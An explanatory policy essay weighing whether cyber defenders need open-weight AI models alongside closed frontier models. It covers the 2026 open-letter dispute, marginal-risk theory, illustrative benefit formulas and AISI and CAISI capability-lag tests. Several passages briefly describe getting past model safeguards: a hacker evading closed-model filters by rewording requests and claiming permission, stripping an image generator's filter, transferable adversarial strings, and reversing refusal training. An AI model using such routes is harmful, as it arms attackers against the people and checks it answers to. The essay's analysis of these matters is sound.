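# Do defenders need open-weight AI models when closed frontier models are available to them?

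## What the question asks

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Critics of releasing the most powerful models this way argue that legitimate defenders of computer systems can already use the strongest closed models, which stay on the developer's own servers, so open release mainly helps people who could not get legitimate access. Supporters reply that closed models refuse defensive work, cost too much, expose private data and allow little adaptation, and that a company or government can cut off a user's access.

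The dispute intensified in July 2026, amid reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. A group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. The companies wrote that in a world where attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied within days in a company post. He agreed with much of the letter, said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

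Both camps have money at stake. As Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold, while the chipmaker Nvidia, a prominent signatory of the letter, gains from every additional model that needs chips. Financial interests don't fully predict companies' positions, since OpenAI signed the letter too. But because so much of the testimony comes from interested parties, tests and incident records deserve more weight than statements of principle.

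### Open weights and closed models

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send text to the model and get text back. With an open-weight model, customers can get a copy of the weights themselves. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let customers take home, while other companies control customers' dealings with it.

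"Open weight" is a weaker condition than "open source". Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* defines an open-source model as one that comes with its training code and information about its training data as well as its weights. The Swiss model Apertus meets that definition, while Meta's Llama is only open-weight. The distinction matters little for what follows, because running or modifying a model takes only the weights. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can lose that status when better ones come out.

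In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists several ways a developer can limit misuse if it keeps a model's weights private. The developer can run filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers, and tighten them when someone finds a way round. It can also monitor how people use the model, ban users, or withdraw the model altogether. For example, CBS News reported that Anthropic discovered people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its protections.

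All such measures are safeguards, as is the training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. A refusal is any case in which a model declines a request or its filters block it, whether the request comes from a criminal or a hospital's security officer.

A developer that controls access can also treat customers differently. Under trusted access, it vets defenders and gives those it approves a more capable or less restricted closed model. OpenAI runs such a scheme, called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes separate tiers of access for approved defenders, matched to their work.

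Most of this ends when the weights are released. A company that hosts an open-weight model as a service can still filter and ban its customers, but nobody can do this to people running private copies. The released model keeps its trained refusals, though AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. The letter's signatories concede that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

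Supporters and critics of open-weight models are largely responding to the same fact, that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are released. Criminals can therefore keep it indefinitely, but so can defenders, without a supplier changing it, retiring it or switching it off in the middle of an emergency. AISI lists both the risk and the benefit.

Six models account for much of the evidence on the question:

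- Claude Mythos Preview is Anthropic's closed model of April 2026, which the company offered only to selected organisations, through a programme named Project Glasswing.
- Claude Fable 5 is a closed Anthropic model for general customers, back in general access since 1 July 2026 according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*.
- GPT-6 Astra is a closed OpenAI model; in August 2026, before its release, the company wrote in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, a danger level in its own safety rules.
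- GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use.
- GLM-5.3 is its successor. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to further training of the same base model, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai first offered it only as a service and planned about two weeks of safety evaluation before releasing the weights.
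- DeepSeek V4-Pro is an open-weight model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek.

The three closed models are American and the three open ones are Chinese. For a Western defender, using an open model has therefore often meant using a Chinese one.

Self-hosting means running a model on hardware the user controls, so that no data goes to the developer. Open weights make this possible, but the hardware can be expensive. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up about 753 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.2 as a service. A defender who buys that service is using an open-weight model without self-hosting it, and their data goes to Z.ai just as it would go to the developer of a closed model.

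Open weights also permit unrestricted fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen data to adapt it to a task. The security company Aisle fine-tunes open-weight models using its own cybersecurity expertise and combines them with closed ones, as its chief scientist explained in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). A harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of steps to follow, connects the models. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep says a decent harness narrows down the code and points the model at the places an attacker could reach, instead of just telling it to find the bugs. Defenders can build a harness around open or closed models, and many of the systems they use combine the two.

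### Who the defenders are

A defender is anyone lawfully protecting systems or people from attack. This includes security engineers and public health agencies preparing for a pandemic. But biological defence involves vaccines and years of physical work, and the balance between attack and defence may be quite different from that in computer security. Most of the available evidence is about computers.

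Much of the daily work in cyber defence is finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software or its settings that let an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. The defender has to find the vulnerability, check that it is real, write a patch and confirm that the attack no longer works. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman urges companies to use AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) at each stage of this work, including sorting the backlog of old warnings. He is also recommending his own company's product, though he says competitors' tools will do.

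Other defenders analyse malicious code found on infected machines to learn what it does and which computers it contacts. Others read attack logs, the records of what an intruder did, to reconstruct the sequence of events and find out which passwords the intruder took.

These jobs closely resemble attacking. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told Begeek that asking an AI to exploit a bug can be a key step in checking that the bug is real and worth fixing. Jaya Baloo, Aisle's security chief, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026) that the capability that helps someone develop an attack also helps with vulnerability research, repair and incident response. She grants that restrictions can slow the spread of dangerous skills and gain time, but objects that they burden short-staffed defenders more than attackers.

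Whether defenders need open-weight models depends on the defender. Large technology and security firms have specialists, money and a name that a developer's vetting team will recognise. They are the most likely to get the strongest closed models, so the critics' argument that closed models are enough fits them best.

Incident responders investigate break-ins during or just after the attack, when time is short. Their material is full of real attack commands and stolen credentials, so they have reason to worry that filters will flag them as intruders and that using a closed model means sending this material to an outside company. An application for trusted access is of little use if the answer arrives after the intruder has left, which is presumably why Brockman tells organisations to apply and practise beforehand.

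Volunteers maintain open-source software, which the letter's signatories say supports most of the internet. A maintainer may work alone, with no budget or security team. According to Baloo, AI-assisted vulnerability reports are already overwhelming maintainers. They need help sorting the reports and fixing the flaws, and a model that only finds more flaws could add to their workload.

Hospitals, small utilities and local governments run systems on which people's lives can depend, often with few security staff, and they are regular targets. Axios, citing Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, reported that at least one in five cyber incidents were aimed at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Few of these organisations could self-host a very large model, and many would struggle to operate a closed one. In *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI asks governments to get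 these organisations capable defensive AI and hands-on help through trusted security providers. OpenAI has a similar partner programme, which it presents in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) as a way to build its models into products that defenders already use. A hospital may therefore benefit from a frontier model through a supplier, without holding an account, and may benefit in the same way from an open-weight model that the supplier runs.

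Governments outside the developer's country, and the banks and public services that answer to them, also worry because their access depends on a foreign company and the government that regulates it. Nino Antulov-Fantulin, who lectures on machine learning for finance at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that financial institutions fear sending sensitive information to distant servers and want to control where a model runs. Vetting alone cannot meet that concern, because a bank that passes every check can still be sending its data abroad.

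### Three questions that people merge

"Do defenders need open weights?" runs together three questions, and it is perfectly consistent to answer yes to one and no to another.

1. Do defenders need any open-weight models at all? The alternative is a world with closed models only.
2. Do defenders need open weights at the frontier? The alternative is closed frontier models, with weaker open ones beside them.
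3. Does one further release help defenders? The alternative is whatever they have on the day before it.

"Need" is also ambiguous. It can mean that defenders can't do a job without open weights, or only that the job would be slower, more expensive or less private without them. The second kind of need is much easier to establish, and it may still matter a great deal to a hospital with little money.

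Much of the argument supports an answer to one question but is used to answer another. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the AI platform self-hosted GLM-5.2 when closed models blocked its analysis of a break-in. This is evidence that defenders need some open-weight model, but it doesn't by itself show that they need the next one, because GLM-5.2 was already out and nobody can recall it. Similarly, the letter's appeal to "comparable capabilities" supports giving defenders strong models, but a closed model would be enough wherever defenders actually get trusted access to it. To make the case for open weights at the frontier, supporters also have to show that some defenders don't get that access, or get it in a form they can't use.

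Separating the questions also makes Amodei's position easier to understand. He welcomes harmless open-weight models and wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would rely on those tests to determine whether open models pose an increased risk. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and a system in which only a few selected organisations hold frontier cyber capabilities. Closed models could in principle serve its aim of a "broad constellation of defenders".

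Whether defenders need one further open-weight release depends on its marginal defensive benefit, meaning the defensive work its open weights make possible beyond what defenders can already do with the closed and older open models they have. This benefit can be large for one defender and almost zero for another. A maintainer without trusted access gains if the new model catches flaws that GLM-5.2 misses. A security firm that already works with Mythos Preview gains no new capability from a weaker open model, though it may gain privacy or lower costs.

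Timing also matters. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. During the lag, vetted defenders may have a head start, a period when they have a capability that attackers cannot yet get from open-weight models. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, and Brockman says OpenAI began restricting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders to give them an advantage over attackers. But time spent on vetting shortens the head start. If vetting takes three months of a six-month lag, the defender gets three months, and a defender who never passes gets no head start. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, also objects that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait for the most powerful tools and attackers carry on.

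A head start also helps defenders only to the extent that they complete repairs during it. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme, argues that the new frontier models have sped up finding flaws more than fixing them, and that the US government has prioritised restricting models over helping critical infrastructure. If that is right, some of the time gained by holding models back is wasted. When an open-weight model catches up, the defenders whom vetting excluded get the capability on the same day as attackers, with their repairs still to do.

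## The theoretical argument: what open weights add once closed models exist

The critics' case has four steps.

1. Legitimate defenders can get closed models.
2. The best closed models are more capable than the best open-weight models.
3. Developers of closed models screen out attackers.
4. So an open release adds more to attack than to defence, because defenders already have something better and attackers don't.

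Defensive work closely resembles attacking, so a filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also stop some defenders, and loosening it enough for those defenders will let some attackers through. Trusted access schemes try to avoid this tradeoff by judging the customer instead of the request, but they help only the defenders they vet.

### Origins, 2020 to 2024

The argument rests on an idea from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which asks whether publishing AI research helps people who misuse it more than people who guard against misuse. The paper argues that the answer depends largely on "counterfactual possession", the extent to which each side would have obtained the same knowledge anyway. Publishing something that attackers or defenders already have does little to help them. Critics of open weights rely on the point about defenders,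 arguing that a defender with a good closed model already has most of what an open release would bring.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used this to argue against releasing the weights of some future models. They also adopted Shevlane and Dafoe's other factors: whether each side can absorb and apply what it gets, how many people will help look for solutions, whether good solutions exist, and how hard they are to spread. For ordinary software, these factors usually favour defenders. Attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, and developers can write a patch that fully fixes the problem and distribute it automatically. For AI, Seger and colleagues tentatively expected the factors to favour attackers. Nobody understands how an advanced model works well enough to locate faults reliably, fixes tend to be partial, and people running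 their own copies may never install them.

But that reasoning is about flaws in AI models. When a defender uses a model to find a bug in a web server, the bug is an ordinary software flaw that can be patched in the usual way, so this part of the 2023 argument doesn't apply well to the current dispute about cyber defence.

The point that people can easily strip safeguards from released models does carry over. Deleting a single line of code removed the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Open weights can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used two open models to find strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests, and the method also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

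As an alternative, they proposed structured access, in which people use a model through a service that the developer controls, with extra privileges for researchers and auditors. They admitted that this approach has shortcomings too. They argued that developers should keep some highly capable models closed at first, but that a later release might be safe once society had better protection.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that most work on the dangers of open models lacked a proper baseline. They focused on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Their method is to identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions.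 They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Some of Kapoor and Bommasani's group worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

Kapoor and colleagues examined automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They explicitly assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep having better access to the best detection tools, including tools built on open models. The argument that open release is fairly safe therefore relied on the same optimistic view of defenders' access as the argument that open release is unnecessary. Both arguments are weaker if many defenders lack good tools.

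They also doubted that developers of closed models can reliably spot attackers, since looking for vulnerabilities isn't in itself misuse. They acknowledged that their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or to count what society loses when a developer doesn't release.

The US government took up the marginal approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The report's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for calling a risk or benefit marginal: it must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, it must be greater than with older or simpler technology, and it must come from future open models, beyond those developers have already released.

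If attackers hardly need a new open model because they already have last year's, defenders may hardly need it either. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute one more.

The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and the lag between closed and open models. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the same capabilities. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models against a baseline.

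Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the best-known reply in favor of open weights in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He accepted that bad actors would get open models too, but argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep small-time criminals in check.

This answer works best for well-funded defenders, who need the least help. A national security agency can outspend a gang of extortionists, but a county hospital may well be unable to, unless someone richer defends it. Zuckerberg's emphasis has also shifted since 2024, when he presented the strength of large institutions as the protection. In an essay of August 2026, he worried that the balance of power will favour large institutions over individuals if labs building AI for companies and governments take the lead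 (Fortune, 2026). Meta also has a commercial reason to favour open release, since it has struggled to keep up with rivals that keep their best models closed.

### The dispute in 2026

The open letter that Microsoft shepherded appeared on 24 July 2026 with 25 signatories. Simon Willison counted 235 by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and the total kept rising. Besides asking for comparable capabilities, the signatories argue that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because outsiders can't see when a closed system is faulty or has been breached.

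The point about many teams supports wide access, which a closed model on general sale could provide. Single points of failure are a better argument for open weights specifically. Competing closed suppliers would reduce the danger, but a defender with its own copy of a model can keep working even if every supplier fails or refuses. Nvidia made a similar point when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that promotes open models for defence. According to Axios, Nvidia argued that defenders who can't run and adapt AI on their own machines are constrained when speed matters most. It also said that the world needs both open and closed models.

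Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. His first worry was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States, and he said that releasing the weights makes no difference to that. His second was misuse. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open models wouldn't prevent misuse, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. One could add that such a ban would take open models away from law-abiding defenders while attackers kept using them.

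He gives biology as an example of a field where broad access may favour attackers, and he doesn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He says the pre-release testing he asks for would have to be global to work, and would have to include China. Tests can measure what a model can do in an attack and, with more effort, what it can do in defence. Settling the dispute empirically would also require a survey of defenders, because model tests don't measure how many hospitals and maintainers have no usable alternative, which depends on prices, filters and vetting queues.

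Joshua Saxe, who writes a newsletter on AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting either kind of model is a mistake. He wants developers to make their best cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. This would give defenders the access that critics of open weights assume they already have. Saxe says wide access gives defenders an unfair advantage, because attackers avoid services where dedicated teams watch and block them. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before they ship it.

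Saxe also wants American labs to release stronger open-weight models, because he fears that most AI in democracies could end up running on models that are under indirect Chinese control and carry out commands on everyone's servers. He concedes that stronger American open models would give attackers more capability to use unobserved, but he considers that the lesser danger. His argument has little to do with what defenders can't do today, and it would hold even if the new American model were no better at finding bugs than GLM-5.2.

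Some of Saxe's evidence is weaker than his tone suggests. He is reassured that AI hasn't yet revolutionised attackers' operations. But a few weeks earlier, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he had partly explained why it hadn't. Until GLM-5.2, he wrote, attackers who wanted a capable agent had to use closed services that logged everything they did. If he was right, we can infer little from the lack of change so far about what will happen once attackers can run a capable agent in private.

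### A simple model of the benefit

A small formula helps show where the two camps disagree. Suppose that the critics are right that closed models are better, so a defender uses an open one only for tasks that no closed model will do. Divide defenders into groups. For group *i*:

- *n* is the number of defenders in the group.
- *a* is the share of their tasks that a closed model will in fact do for them. Refusals, failed vetting, unaffordable prices and data that can't leave the building all lower it.
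- *q* is the quality of the open model, from 0 to 1.
- *k* is the cost to the group of running it, on the same scale.

The benefit of open weights is then

$$B = \sum_i n_i\,(1 - a_i)\,\max(0,\; q - k_i)$$

The max(0, …) is there because a defender who finds the open model more trouble than it is worth simply won't run it.

The cost *k* covers more than hardware. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that users of open weights avoid the developer's usage charges but must pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking results. A cheap model can raise the total cost if it produces many poor leads, while a small model used for initial sorting in a good harness may lower it.

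In an invented example, closed models do 95% of tasks for 100 large defenders but only 60% for 900 small ones. Running an open model costs each large defender 0.1 and each small one 0.5, because the small ones have no specialists. If the open model's quality is 0.8, the large group gains 100 × 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 3.5 and the small group gains 900 × 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 108, for a total of 111.5.

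| Case (illustrative numbers) | Large defenders | Small defenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.5 | 108 | 111.5 |
| Closed models do 90% of small defenders' tasks | 3.5 | 27 | 30.5 |
| An open model of quality 0.7 already exists | 0.5 | 36 | 36.5 |
| Both of these changes together | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Small defenders' running cost falls to 0.2 | 3.5 | 216 | 219.5 |
| Small defenders' running cost rises to 0.8 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

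Almost all of the benefit in the starting case goes to small defenders, so the objection that banks and security firms already have excellent closed models applies to only 3% of the total. But small defenders also find it hardest to run a model themselves. If their running cost reaches the model's quality, they gain nothing, and open release helps only firms that hardly needed it. A supplier who hosts the open model for small defenders would do more good than a modest improvement in the model.

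Better closed access is a substitute for open release. Raising the small group's *a* from 0.6 to 0.9 removes nearly three quarters of the benefit of open release. Developers could do that by refusing fewer requests, vetting users faster and charging less. The critics' argument is therefore strongest as a claim about how closed access could work, and whether developers provide such access can be checked against their record.

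The formula doesn't count the benefit of using an open model to do a task more cheaply or privately when a closed model would also have done it. It weights all tasks equally, though one analysis during a live break-in may matter more than a hundred routine scans. It also assumes that a model's usefulness rises smoothly with its quality, but a model may be useless for a job until its quality reaches some threshold.

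### The same sum for attackers

Attackers get a matching sum. Let *m* be the number of attackers in a group, *b* the share of their tasks that closed models will do for them in spite of screening, and *c* their cost of running an open model:

$$A = \sum_j m_j\,(1 - b_j)\,\max(0,\; q - c_j)$$

The critics hold that *b* is close to zero, so open weights keep nearly their full value to an attacker. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, gives a reason to doubt this. He describes a modestly skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past them by rewording his requests and claiming to have permission.

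Uren's main argument is that open-weight models released by June 2026 were already good enough for the hacker in his example to switch to one and lose nothing. A government would therefore gain little by restricting the newest closed model or another open-weight one, and would do better to tighten security in its own systems and in private ones.

Existing alternatives reduce the attackers' sum in the same way as the defenders'. Suppose there are 20 skilled attackers (*b* = 0.6, *c* = 0.1) and 200 opportunists (*b* = 0.2, *c* = 0.5), again with invented numbers. A new open model of quality 0.8 is worth 5.6 + 48 = 53.6 to them. If a model of quality 0.7 is already out, the new one adds only 16.8. The attackers' and defenders' gains both shrink by about two thirds. Supporters of open release therefore can't call a new model harmless because older ones are nearly as good and still claim its full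 value for defence, and critics can't dismiss its value for defence on the same grounds and still count its full harm.

In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so on that test at least, releasing gpt-oss-120b added little to what anyone could already download.

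The argument from existing alternatives faces two good objections. First, Uren concedes that the Chinese open model he discusses was weaker than closed ones at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so older open models may be an adequate alternative for routine break-ins but a poor one for the hardest work. Second, if everyone compares each release only with the previous one, small steps can add up to a large one that nobody approved.

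Subtracting the attackers' total (53.6) from the defenders' total (111.5) doesn't show whether release does net good, because the totals count different kinds of task. A single successful attack on a hospital may do more harm than a hundred patched bugs prevent. With these numbers, release does net good only if an attacker's task does less than about 2.1 times the harm that a defensive task prevents. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it surely differs between website vandalism and attacks on a power grid. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult".

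Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a fuller model that makes the same problem explicit. He asks how long each group would take to find an adequate substitute if a developer withheld a model. Each group *i* finds one at random, at a steady rate λ, so that after *t* years the share still without a substitute is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. That share is also what an immediate release would add, since everyone else would have the capability anyway:

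$$\Delta C_i(t) = q_i\, e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

Here *q* is how useful the capability is to the group. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or buy access through middlemen, take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43. If *q* is the same for both, release adds 39% of the capability's value for a sophisticated attacker after one year and 50% for a defender, because withholding would have delayed the defender more.

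The case for open release is weaker once Commey considers opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route to the capability and so gain nearly its full value from release. Whether release does good overall then depends on how many opportunists there are, how much harm each does, how much defenders achieve, and how heavily one counts the fact that the weights can never be taken back. He compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each comes out best for some plausible-looking numbers, and how often it does depends heavily on the ranges he allows. The rates are assumptions too. We can therefore use the theory to decide what to measure, but we can't choose a policy from it alone.

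### The value of a head start

The calculations above treat release as a single decision, but a developer can also keep a model closed at first and release its weights later. Critics who have no hope of stopping open models permanently can still want this delay.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues for delaying the spread of AI capabilities but does not believe they can be restricted permanently. She observes that the cost of building the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly. A capability that takes a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping a given capability, such as breaking into a power grid, from criminals indefinitely would therefore mean monitoring more and more people, with less and less success.

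She calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Operators of critical infrastructure can rework their security, and developers can build new capabilities into widely used defensive products before attackers have them. Much of this work needs no AI. She would lengthen the buffer modestly by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

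The buffer may be short. Most people who commented to NTIA in 2024 estimated that open models lag closed ones by six months to a year and a half, while the Knight First Amendment Institute has published an argument that the gap between frontier and public capabilities is now at most a few months. Toner also warns that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release.

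Commey states what early access has to achieve. The chosen defenders must finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ per year, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right)$$

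At his baseline rate for sophisticated attackers, with a six-month window and an average deployment time of one year, defenders finish in time in about 32% of cases. Doubling the window to a year raises that only to 44%. Keeping the six-month window and halving the average deployment time to six months raises it to 52%, and cutting deployment time to three months raises it to 74%. These numbers are again illustrative, but it is plausible that, past a certain point, help with installing fixes protects defenders more than further delay does. The fixes are also the part that AI developers control least.

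How much the excluded defenders gain from someone else's head start depends on the kind of work. If a vetted company finds a flaw in a widely used web server and the maintainers publish a patch, every hospital that installs it is safer, including those that have never used an AI model. For this kind of work, the critics have a strong case for closed-first release, provided that repairs keep pace with discoveries. Other work has to be done by the local defender, such as patching a utility's in-house software, fixing a town council's badly configured network or reading the logs of a break-in that started an hour ago. For those jobs, the defender needs a model that will do the work that day.

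## Controlled tests of how well open models do defenders' work

Researchers have measured how much capability defenders give up by running an open model instead of the best closed one, both as a lag in months and as a difference in scores on the same tasks. Most of the large tests measure skill at attacking, but their results are informative for defenders, who need many of the same skills. Fewer researchers have tested models on everyday defensive work such as reading logs and writing alarm rules.

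### The lag in months

AISI used two kinds of test in its July 2026 study. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security background, and the hardest 8 need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older.

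The other test was a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and on average got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a step or because it can't keep a long task on track. The difference would matter to a defender because a good harness can divide a long task into short ones but can't easily make up for a missing skill.

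AISI concluded that the two open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model for cyber work, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months, outside that range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

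Other groups have reached similar figures. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart to AISI, combined several cyber benchmarks and also found the model level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work and estimated its lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But on the research organisation Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate a lag of about 5.7 months for open models in general, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities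 are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

In November 2026 Wired reported on a study that compared an open model with a closed one reserved for approved partners. Vals, which evaluates AI models, had built two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. If the overall figures are simple averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model did slightly better in the easier one, by about 78% to 75%.

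An attempt with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3 in tokens, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks the low price gives defenders a strong incentive to use open models, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The open model in this study would have been a bargain for someone checking a simple network for security holes. But the test was an attack exercise, so it provides little evidence of whether a defender could interpret the results or close the holes.

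### What a few months can cost

A lag of four months sounds modest, but how much capability it represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. CAISI's method makes this fairly easy to see. It assumes that each model *i* has an underlying ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and that the model succeeds with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to a table of results. On the scale it uses for its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or about 91%. One can then look up when the best closed model had the open model's ability. If the frontier gains *v* points a month at a steady rate, the lag is roughly

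$$L \approx \frac{\theta_{\text{closed}} - \theta_{\text{open}}}{v}$$

With the same lag, a faster frontier means a larger loss for the defender. GLM-5.2's four months included April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three stronger closed models show how much could change in four months:

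| Test (percentage score) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Fixing reported bugs in public projects | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

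In the first test, ExploitBench, the model gets a flawed version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can (code that takes advantage of a flaw). GLM-5.2 earned a little over a third of Mythos Preview's score.

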